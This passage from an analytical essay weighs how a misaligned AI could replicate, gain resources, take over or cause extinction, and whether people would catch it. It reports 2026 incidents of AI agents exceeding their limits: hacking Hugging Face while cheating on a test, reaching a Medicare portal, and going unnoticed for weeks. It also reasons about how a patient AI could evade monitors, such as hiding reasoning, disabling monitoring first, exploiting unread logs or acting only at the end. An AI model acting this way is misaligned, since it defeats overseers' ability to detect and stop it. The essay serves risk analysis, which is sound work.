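- copying a model's weights out of the place where its developer keeps them;
- getting the copy to run on other computers;
- keeping it running for a long time.

When UK AISI introduced RepliBench, the five leading models it tested could rent cloud computers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

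The tests measure separate parts of the replication process, often with simulated banks and cloud companies, so a score above 60% doesn't mean that an AI would manage to replicate 60% of the time. UK AISI also stresses that the improvement has occurred only in controlled, simplified environments. If an AI had an independent 60% chance of passing each of the four stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. But if it could make ten independent attempts, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that its failures didn't lead anyone to stop it.

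UK AISI designed RepliBench mainly to show what models can't do. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all may still be unable to. As scores rise, the tests therefore provide less reassurance. The published scores come from models tested in 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better.

An escaped AI would have to pay for its computers or keep stealing them. Suppose each copy costs $1,000 a month to run, and the AI spends everything its copies earn on running more copies. The table shows how many copies it would have after a year if it started with ten.

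| Monthly earnings per copy | Copies after a year |
|---|---|
| $900 | 3 |
| $1,050 | 18 |
| $1,500 | About 1,300 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the margin between earnings and costs. An escaped AI doing honest work would compete with legal copies of similar models, whose owners would cut their prices until the margin was small. It would also have to pay for concealment. Crime might bring in more per copy, but victims complain, so an AI that grew faster through crime would probably be easier to find.

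An AI would also need suitable hardware. The largest models need many specialised chips working closely together, and a few companies own most of the data centres that house these chips. An AI could spread across thousands of ordinary computers only if it could run on much weaker machines, which might make it slower or less capable. Stealing computing power could help an AI get started, but it is a poor way to obtain enough for millions of copies of a very large model.

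### Taking what people offer

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that a superintelligence wouldn't have to steal or trick its way to power, because people would already have put it in charge of much of the economy. The essay gives its author's opinion, not necessarily that of MIRI as a whole.

Its argument starts with how useful AI is. In 2016 Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Once an improvement like this is available, competitors have to match it, and it soon becomes standard. Companies generally want the best AI they can afford and replace it when a better one appears. By the time an AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, people will therefore probably have connected it to the power grid, the financial system and whatever else it can improve.

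People would also have a reason to stop supervising the AI. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other does what its AI suggests. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more. Firms that insist on understanding their AI's decisions will therefore lose business to those that don't.

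Taking the power back would be hard. If a hospital that used to save 100 patients a week saves 200 with AI, then removing the AI means letting 100 people die every week. The essay accepts that people could still refuse or withdraw access at many points, but it accuses optimists of confusing what people could do with what they will probably do. This is the best answer to the checkpoints argument. A checkpoint protects nobody if the people in charge of it earn money by waving everything through. (Whether governments could agree to shut down a dangerous system in an emergency is a separate problem.)

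Recent history partly supports the essay. By its account, early safety researchers debated how strictly developers would isolate a powerful AI, but developers gave their models the contents of the internet and let them run computer code with little supervision. Andon Market is a small example of the same willingness, since its owners signed a lease and gave Luna the money.

However, the investment firms are a convenient example because each trade is small, the results arrive quickly, and a mistake mostly hurts the firm that made it. Even so, unsupervised trading can be disastrous. In 2012 faulty software cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $400 million in under an hour, and the firm soon lost its independence. Where one error could kill people, as in aviation or nuclear power, regulators and insurers can make careful supervision cheaper than recklessness. Competition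 pushes companies to give AI more control, but how much they give it depends partly on who pays for accidents.

An AI that runs something also doesn't necessarily control all of it. For example, one that schedules a power station's maintenance may not be able to disable the station's safety equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the formal limits on a system's authority may not match its technical access, and that human approval gives little protection when it becomes routine. Both problems are likely to grow as companies rely on AI for more decisions. But in the pluralistic economy that Timothy B. Lee expects, each AI would run only part of the economy.

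Events in 2026 partly tested the essay's prediction. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents apparently attacked another AI company. In September, the Associated Press reported a further pause, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to Axios, OpenAI also planned to let only a small group of testers use the full hacking abilities of an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra.

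These decisions count against the essay's claim that people will immediately connect the most powerful system to everything it can improve. They also weaken the pessimistic conclusion Swoboda and colleagues drew from the laboratories' refusal to pause in 2023. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had caused trouble, and it still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. More importantly, it was holding back new models. Taking away a system that hospitals and banks already depend on is much harder, and nobody has yet had to do that on a large scale.

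### Can people withhold the means?

In the earlier example of ten routes to catastrophe, a shared requirement that the AI had only a 10% chance of meeting reduced its overall chance of success from 89% to 9%. That calculation assumed the AI had only one way to meet the requirement. If it could instead obtain the means to act by hiring people, by theft, or because people handed them over, and each had an independent 10% chance of working, it would meet the requirement 27% of the time and its overall chance of success would be 24%.

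If people were 80% likely to give an AI these resources for ordinary commercial reasons, the overall chance would rise to 75%. Preventing all theft and hiring would then reduce it only to 71%. Better computer security and stricter rules for hiring websites would help against an AI that had escaped from its owners, but would do little to stop one whose owners were pleased with it.

Every route to catastrophe requires some means of acting on the world, but most such means have many substitutes. An AI that needs a parcel moved can choose among hundreds of thousands of people, and if one website bans it, it can try another. People can't realistically deny all AIs this kind of help while also using them to run businesses.

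The substitutes become scarcer as the AI needs more. A small number of companies and governments control access to armies, national power grids and enough chips to run millions of copies of a large model. A hostile AI would find these hard to steal and couldn't rent them by the hour. Needing them could be a binding constraint on some routes to catastrophe, unless the owners give the AI control themselves, but it wouldn't constrain a route that needed only a few helpers and a modest amount of money.

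## Is killing everyone harder than taking control?

How much help and machinery an AI would need depends on which catastrophe it was trying to cause. To take control of the world, it would have to defeat or win over everyone who could resist, but it could ignore a farmer on a remote island. To cause extinction, it would have to kill that farmer too. A constraint can therefore bind for extinction without binding for takeover.

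People often blur the distinction between killing everyone and taking control when they estimate the danger from AI. Many who work on AI quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds, and that some of these people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be predicting very different outcomes.

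### Could an AI kill everybody at once?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American that his team asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. A global disaster or the collapse of society didn't count as extinction.

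The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this, so they looked for one by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change, which many people already regard as existential threats.

Extinction is hard to cause because a small number of survivors could prevent it. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Killing 99% of today's roughly 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million, and killing 99.9999% would still leave about 8,200. The survivors would also tend to be the hardest people to reach, so each further reduction would probably be more difficult than the last.

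RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Such a war would still cause mass casualties, and an AI might help start one. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, RAND considered how an AI might deceive the officials who decide whether to launch.

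The team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction or rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. An AI would have to find and kill them separately, while the infrastructure it runs on would, in the report's words, "almost certainly shut down".

Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everybody either, because people could move towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and Vermeer says industry could make enough of them to leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of the team's hypothesis, though it says AI's role is unclear. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide the purpose and effects from everyone who might stop it.

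These results are less reassuring than the headlines suggest. RAND ruled out one route and did not rule out another, and its findings on the last nearly refuted its own hypothesis.

Vermeer also lists four things an AI would need, and says its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing;
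- the ability to keep operating without people to support it.

If an AI had an independent 50% chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all four about 6% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because an AI that could deceive the world for years would probably also be good at running machinery. If the last three abilities always came together, the chance of meeting all four requirements would be 25%.

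Vermeer includes the last requirement because killing the final survivors would take further action after society had collapsed, so even an AI that didn't care about its own future would fail if it stopped working too early. People usually discuss this requirement in terms of self-preservation, assuming that an AI would spare the people who keep it running. The heating route may be an exception to Vermeer's reasoning, because the gases would persist for hundreds or thousands of years whether or not the AI did. In The Sociable's summary, the minimum requirements for that route don't include operating without people.

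The requirements look very different for an AI that wants control, or that has already gained it.

| Requirement | Killing everyone suddenly | Taking control | Killing everyone after taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Extinction | Power, for any purpose | Extinction, or indifference to it |
| Control of physical systems | Needed | Needed, but people can operate them | Already obtained |
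| Persuasion and secrecy | Needed | Needed until resistance is hopeless | Mostly unnecessary |
| Operating without people | Needed wherever survivors must be hunted down | Unnecessary | Needed by the end, but people can build the machines first |

### An AI in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory bases its reply to RAND on the right-hand column. It argues that those who seize power usually do so by showing enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and seldom by killing all their subjects. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory says that an AI in control would have billions of years to cause extinction by any method, so the difficulty of doing it suddenly is irrelevant.

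The example of Rotterdam makes conquest look easier than it was. Germany was one of the strongest states in the world, and its army was already fighting its way across the Netherlands when it bombed the city. The takeover also wasn't irreversible, since the Dutch government carried on from London and the country was free again five years later. To take control irreversibly, an AI would have to overcome every country that might come to another's rescue. But the Observatory is right that control doesn't require anything like 99.99% casualties.

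Unlimited time would also greatly help an AI that wanted everyone dead. Suppose an AI in permanent control had only a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. The cumulative chance would be 63% after a century and more than 99% after five centuries. A limit that looked overwhelming in RAND's analysis would then only delay extinction.

However, ruling for longer wouldn't by itself give the AI a motive to kill its subjects. If it had no wish to kill them, the yearly chance of it killing everyone might stay close to zero. Vermeer says that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is plausible for a sudden attack, but less plausible for an AI that had governed for centuries, because it might cause extinction by taking farmland and water for its own industry, without intending to kill anybody.

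RAND's result still matters for two reasons. First, an AI too weak to take over might try to kill everyone anyway, perhaps on behalf of a human with murderous aims, and it would have to succeed while people were resisting it. Second, if sudden extinction is nearly impossible, an AI would have to take control before it could kill everyone, so a defence that prevented takeover would also prevent extinction. The Observatory's reply therefore shows that takeover is the step people need to prevent, not that extinction is easy.

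### Do three routes tell us about the others?

The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. RAND's team was trying to predict what something much more intelligent than themselves would do, the same problem Yudkowsky raises about Deep Blue's moves.

Some of RAND's reasoning applies only to the method of killing it addressed. For example, the number of nuclear warheads is irrelevant to a weapon that nobody has invented. But RAND also observes that people are numerous, dispersed and adaptable, which makes it hard to kill everyone with any weapon that has to reach them one community at a time, including weapons not yet invented.

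Dispersion gives no protection in the heating scenario, because making the whole planet uninhabitable would kill people wherever they are. A study of known routes can therefore support a fairly general claim about attacks on people, but a much weaker one about changes to their environment. Nobody knows how many ways a superintelligence might find to make such changes.

RAND's team mostly examined the methods one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several, so that no single one would have to be as lethal. They added that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Humanity's long survival is only weak evidence against this. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, says that some past cataclysms might wipe people out if they happened now.

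RAND's three results are weaker evidence for the pessimists than a simple count would imply. With the invented odds used earlier to judge the scrutiny of scenarios, one survival (heating) and one failure (nuclear war) would raise the probability that workable routes to extinction are plentiful from 50% to 84%, or to 65% if people are bad at finding the routes that work. But the heating scenario survived only as a threat in principle, without a clear account of how an AI would carry it out. RAND also chose threats that already worried people, so a fourth threat chosen at random might well fail.

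### Would an AI keep the people it needs?

RAND's fourth requirement is closely related to an older argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and colleagues. The essay compares an AI's need for people with people's need for plants, and concludes that the AI would preserve people.

(Their essay also warns that worrying about distant extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. *A Response to the Richards et al*, by an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, calls this a typical rhetorical strategy. The disagreement is about priorities, and has no bearing on whether an AI would spare its maintainers.)

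The argument from dependence assumes that the AI cares whether it outlasts its victims and correctly judges how long it could run without them. Even if both are true, dependence protects only the people the AI needs. Ajeya Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. Those workers need food, medicine and families, and modern supply chains are so complex that an AI might have trouble telling who was dispensable. But needing some people doesn't give the AI a reason to keep everyone alive, so dependence is a much weaker protection against mass casualties than against extinction.

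The comparison with plants also counts against the conclusion. People preserve the plants they depend on, but they also clear forests, breed crops to suit themselves and decide what grows where. The plants have no control over these decisions.

### How long will AI need people?

The protection lasts until AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed when that will happen in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Cotra still thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

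They agree about what self-sufficiency means and about much of what exists today. They disagree mainly about how quickly things will change and what will limit that change, which is typical of arguments about AI and extinction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract and compare arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. When optimists and pessimists about existential risk contradicted each other, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the finding gives some hope that evidence could settle the question, since forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong.

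Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra believes that the robots' AI limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing designs much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up a fragile object takes exactly the right amount of force, which a human hand judges with a great many touch sensors. The interviewer, Clara Collier, recalls the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we lack even the sensors to collect suitable training data. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar to compensate for the limits of cameras.

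Lee worries even more about durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot does seven days' work before it breaks, and other robots need two days' work to repair it and make the spare parts. Repairs would take up 29% of the fleet's labour, which is wasteful but sustainable. If each repair took eight days' work, the robots could never keep up, however many there were, and people would have to do the rest.

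Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the discussion, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He also cites Waymo, whose self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly long before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a driver. Once somebody has built a humanoid robot with all the important human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones.

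This is good evidence about ordinary commerce, but weaker evidence about a world in which much better AI designs the robots and finds the faults. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs, perhaps after the world's machines were given bigger knobs.

Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. He argues that thousands of specialists in Taiwan have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

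Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AIs to do those specialists' jobs, because AI developers want more chips than Taiwan's manufacturers can make. Or, she says, AIs may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the staff would increase production much, because the routine work in chip factories is probably automated already and people are there mostly to fix what breaks.

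Trial and error in a chip factory would take physical time, however quickly the AI learned. Whether it had enough time would depend on how long its existing chips lasted. If 10% of the remaining chips failed each year, 12% of the original stock would still be working after twenty years, perhaps enough to finish the job. If 30% failed each year, fewer than one in a thousand would still be working. The AI would also need electricity throughout. An AI that had taken control without killing the specialists would avoid this problem, because it could ask them or watch them work.

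Full self-sufficiency, when AIs no longer need people, is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks less demanding ones may matter more to policymakers. She imagines an AI population that relies on millions of robots and only a thousand or so unskilled people, who wear cameras on their heads and take instructions through earpieces. Lee agrees that something similar could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, but he thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

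His reason is that the remaining work is spread across many places. Even if robots do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody must be at the mine to do the other 1%, and that person can't also be connecting a cable under a building somewhere else. If a million such places each needed one person on hand day and night, staffing them would take 4.2 million people working 40 hours a week, even though they would spend most of their time waiting. Automating more of each job wouldn't reduce that number until robots could do all of it.

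The exact number of people an AI needs is important because small groups are easier to control. Cotra points out that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might get by with those it could coerce and those willing to betray everyone else. She would like researchers to map the whole process of making and powering AI, count the people it requires and track how that count falls.

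An AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some alternative, but he suspects that the advantages of a living body, such as the ability to heal a cut finger, depend on a kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He notes that engineers can build airliners but are nowhere near making a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one.

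This is the same dispute as the earlier one about nanotechnology, and it also depends on how many experiments would be needed, which is unknown. Because of this dispute, slow progress in robotics is only partly reassuring. If robot hands hadn't improved in three years, that would be good evidence against the robot route to self-sufficiency, but little evidence against the nanotechnology route.

Lee expects specialised machines, rather than humanoids, to do 95% to 99% of the work in most jobs, with people doing the rest. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, or if automation of any kind stopped spreading through chip and power production.

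### Ruling people it still depends on

In Lee's society of people with earpieces, an AI has taken over without being self-sufficient. People could live for decades under such a system, and the AI would keep them alive because it needed them.

Lee thinks, or at least hopes, that people wouldn't put up with this. Together, workers could eventually stop the machines with a general strike, but a worker who refused alone would achieve nothing and might lose access to food or medicine. Plantation owners depended almost completely on enslaved people's labour, yet in many places they kept control for centuries, although in Haiti enslaved people overthrew them.

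This complicates the claim that dependence doesn't constrain takeover at all. An AI might rule people who could still cut off its electricity, and they might still be able to end its rule. Its control would be much more secure if it could watch everyone and prevent them from organising, or if so many lives depended on its services that nobody dared to turn them off. In either case, it would be secure because people couldn't act together against it, and it could achieve that long before robots were able to replace people.

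Cotra also describes a stage well beyond bare self-sufficiency, in which humans are worse than useless at any physical task and every country relies on a fully automated military. Taking over would then be trivial for AI systems that tried. Their dependence on humans would no longer protect people from takeover or extinction, and people might have reached this stage voluntarily, through a series of profitable purchases.

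If an AI took control earlier, it would have good reason to stop depending on the people it ruled, and it could order them to build the robots that would replace them. Lee's forecast of fifty years assumes that robot makers have to earn a profit, satisfy regulators and find customers. An AI that ran the world could ignore those constraints and order factories to switch to making robots, much as governments convert factories in wartime. It would still have to solve the engineering problems, such as making a robot hand that can pick up an egg and a motor that lasts longer than a week.

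## Would it be detected and stopped in time?

An AI could build its robots openly once it ruled the world, but until then it would have to hide its intentions from people who could switch it off. Different routes to catastrophe therefore share a need for secrecy. Discovering what the AI is doing and shutting it down would end all of its plans, whereas a locked laboratory door stops only one.

The earlier example of ten routes, each with a 20% chance of success, assumed that a failed attempt had no consequences for the AI. Suppose instead that the AI tries the routes one at a time, and that after each failure people may discover the AI and shut it down for good.

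| Chance that a failure leads to a permanent shutdown | AI's overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

If half of all failures lead to a shutdown, an AI with three possible routes would have a 31% chance of succeeding, and having ten would hardly raise that chance. The number of routes, which pessimists emphasize, then matters much less than whether the AI's first attempt works.

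Detection doesn't constrain every route equally. If people willingly put an AI in charge, it has nothing to hide except its intentions.

### An AI that waits

Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a capable AI wouldn't make the failed attempts. If people would object to its goals, it would realise that misbehaving while it was weak would get it shut down or retrained. So it would cooperate until people could no longer stop it, and only then act on its own goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

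If he is right, people learn little from watching an AI's behaviour, because a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would behave the same way. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI had a 50% chance of revealing its hostility within a year, a year of good behaviour would lower their estimate to about 5%. If it had only a 1% chance, the estimate would fall only to 9.9%. Its owners would probably still trust the AI more after a good year and give it more freedom.

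But the strategy is hard to carry out. An AI might well develop objectionable goals before it was skilled enough to hide them, so people would probably catch some clumsy systems first and learn from them. A pessimist could answer that developers might only train the next system not to show the same warning signs. The AI would also have to judge correctly when resistance had become futile, without being able to rehearse.

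Developers can monitor a model's reasoning as well as its behaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI programs to check it for signs of trouble. A superintelligence that knew this might keep its plans out of the written reasoning, if it could work them out without writing them down.

### Twenty steps without exposure

Even a patient AI has to act eventually. Suppose its plan has 20 steps that would alarm anyone who noticed them, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays hidden throughout is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table gives the chance for other plans.

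| Risk of exposure at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |

A long plan is vulnerable to detection even when each step carries little risk. But an AI that waits may need fewer suspicious steps. If its owners asked it to carry out 15 steps of a 20-step plan as part of its job, only the other five would risk exposing it, and it would stay hidden 77% of the time.

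The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk of detection and that the steps are independent. A superintelligence might break both assumptions. It could interfere with the monitoring first, so that the other 19 steps carried no risk. It could also choose steps that all rely on the same blind spot, such as logs that nobody reads. If detection of the whole plan depended on a single 5% risk, the AI would stay hidden 95% of the time.

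Dependence between the steps can also help the defenders. Someone who discovers the twentieth step may search old records and find the other 19, so the AI can't assume that a step will stay hidden because nobody noticed it at the time.

### A race between the plan and the response

Exposure only helps if people stop the AI before it finishes. Suppose the AI would need 12 months on average to complete its plan, and people would need three months on average to discover it and stop it effectively. If each event is equally likely to happen at any moment, the AI finishes at a rate of 1/12 per month and people stop it at a rate of 1/3 per month. The AI's chance of finishing first is its share of the combined rate:

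(1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 1/3) = 20%

Now suppose only a quarter of detections lead to an effective response. The rate at which people stop the AI falls to 1/12 per month, the same as the rate at which it finishes, and its chance of winning rises to 50%. In this model, doubling the share of detections that lead to an effective response helps exactly as much as doubling the rate of detection.

The assumption of constant rates is unrealistic and makes the AI's task look easier than it is, because it treats a year-long project as equally likely to finish in its first week and its fiftieth. If the plan took exactly 12 months, the AI would finish before people stopped it less than 2% of the time, or 37% of the time if people acted on only a quarter of detections.

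But the model also assumes that people have something to discover from the first day. An AI that behaved well for most of the year and did everything suspicious in the last week would give them only that week to discover it. If people still took three months on average to stop it, the AI would finish first about 93% of the time.

The speed of a superintelligence's plan and the speed of the response to it may not be independent. The superintelligence might speed up its plan if it realised somebody was suspicious, or slow the response by giving investigators an innocent explanation.

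### How long did the 2026 incidents go unnoticed?

In 2026 several AI companies found that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents provide some real evidence about detection lags.

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an internal test of hacking ability. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and reached credentials for the company's messaging platform.

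Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts, and this system flagged the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. But the company didn't know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. People familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said that by then Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

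OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it didn't realise how significant the messages were.

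Another OpenAI agent went unnoticed for longer. On 18 June, while researching health spending, it reached non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators are still checking. Both say there is no evidence that it reached personal records.

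OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency responsible for the website told the country's cyber-security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

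Anthropic started looking for similar cases after OpenAI's announcement in July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, first in April. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems. It was available for about an hour before the website's automatic security removed it.

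Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Developer's lag | How the victim learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 8–9 days | Its own monitoring |
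| Medicare statistics website | 18 June | Mid-August | About 8 weeks | OpenAI's email of 10 September |
| Anthropic's earliest case | April | 23–24 July | At least 12 weeks | Anthropic's notice in late July, if it was one of the two reached |

The long lags seem to have come more from inattention than clever concealment. Anthropic needed only a day to find what it had missed for about three months. Companies can fix inattention, and OpenAI now requires automated checks of its more capable models' reasoning during tests and training that involve tools. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI used hindsight from the attack to improve the monitors in its investigation, so this estimate may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar attack.

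It is worrying that systems with little reason to hide went unnoticed for so long. Claude mostly believed it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. None of these systems was superintelligent. A superintelligence trying to avoid detection would presumably leave fewer traces, although it would also face better monitoring.

The known cases also understate the average lag, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose people discover half of all incidents after one month and the other half after two years. Six months after the first incidents, every known case would have a lag of one month, even though the true average is more than a year.

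People were still discovering new activity in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki, and that OpenAI acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. A few days later, one of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that new findings pointed to activity before and after the period they had first described.

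Outside investigators may not have seen everything either. A senator's letter to OpenAI, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), cites a New York Times report that the company gave independent auditors data on only one week of the Hugging Face operation. The problem also extends beyond two developers. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian news report, says that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May and that Meta has also admitted to an incident.

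### From noticing to stopping

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems but couldn't stop the agents. From 13 to 19 July, the agents targeted OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. Exposing one attempt hadn't ended the others because Hugging Face didn't know where the agents came from, and OpenAI didn't know the agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Detecting one plan therefore helps people uncover an AI's other plans only if they can trace what they found back to the AI.

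American officials might have the same difficulty in a larger crisis. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded.

A response can also fix the immediate problem without addressing its cause. After the outage in early July, OpenAI closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and had a new way to communicate. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it responded much more effectively by stopping the tests and isolating the main model's weights. It could do this because it controlled the computers the model ran on.

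Safeguards on other AI systems hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the attackers' commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a criminal. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Defenders who prepare such a model in advance would save time when responding to an attack.

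False alarms give people another reason not to act. Suppose a monitor catches every harmful run of an AI but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. If one run in 100,000 is harmful, staff will receive about 100 false alarms for each real one, and may stop taking alarms seriously. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule favours caution, but a hostile AI could try to cause so many false alarms that the company abandons the rule.

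Other AIs might help stop a plan. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and a few took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. Like a human conspirator with many accomplices, an AI that relied on many others would risk some of them refusing or working against it. But the agents' objections didn't stop the attack, and a superintelligence might work only with copies of itself.

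### Could people agree to shut it down?

A company can stop a test on its own computers, but shutting down an AI that much of the world relied on would require many people to agree. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that they wouldn't agree in time. Its example is researchers discovering that everyone must turn off the internet for three days to avert a disaster. No scientist or politician has the trust of every major country and political party, so opponents would organise and the plan would fail.

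Anyone who proposed a deliberate blackout to stop an AI would need very convincing evidence that it was dangerous, and some experts would probably say that it was safe. The blackout that hit New York in 2003 may have killed 90 people, and about 700 died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. The essay also gives an example from 1931, when the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics said that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and Americans were asked to dim their lights for one minute instead.

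The Edison story is weak evidence, because honouring an inventor would not justify endangering anyone. Governments have acted much faster when they believed lives were at stake. American authorities grounded civilian aircraft within hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in early 2020 many governments closed schools and businesses within weeks. However, a single authority controlled American airspace, and countries began their pandemic closures at different times, after the virus had spread.

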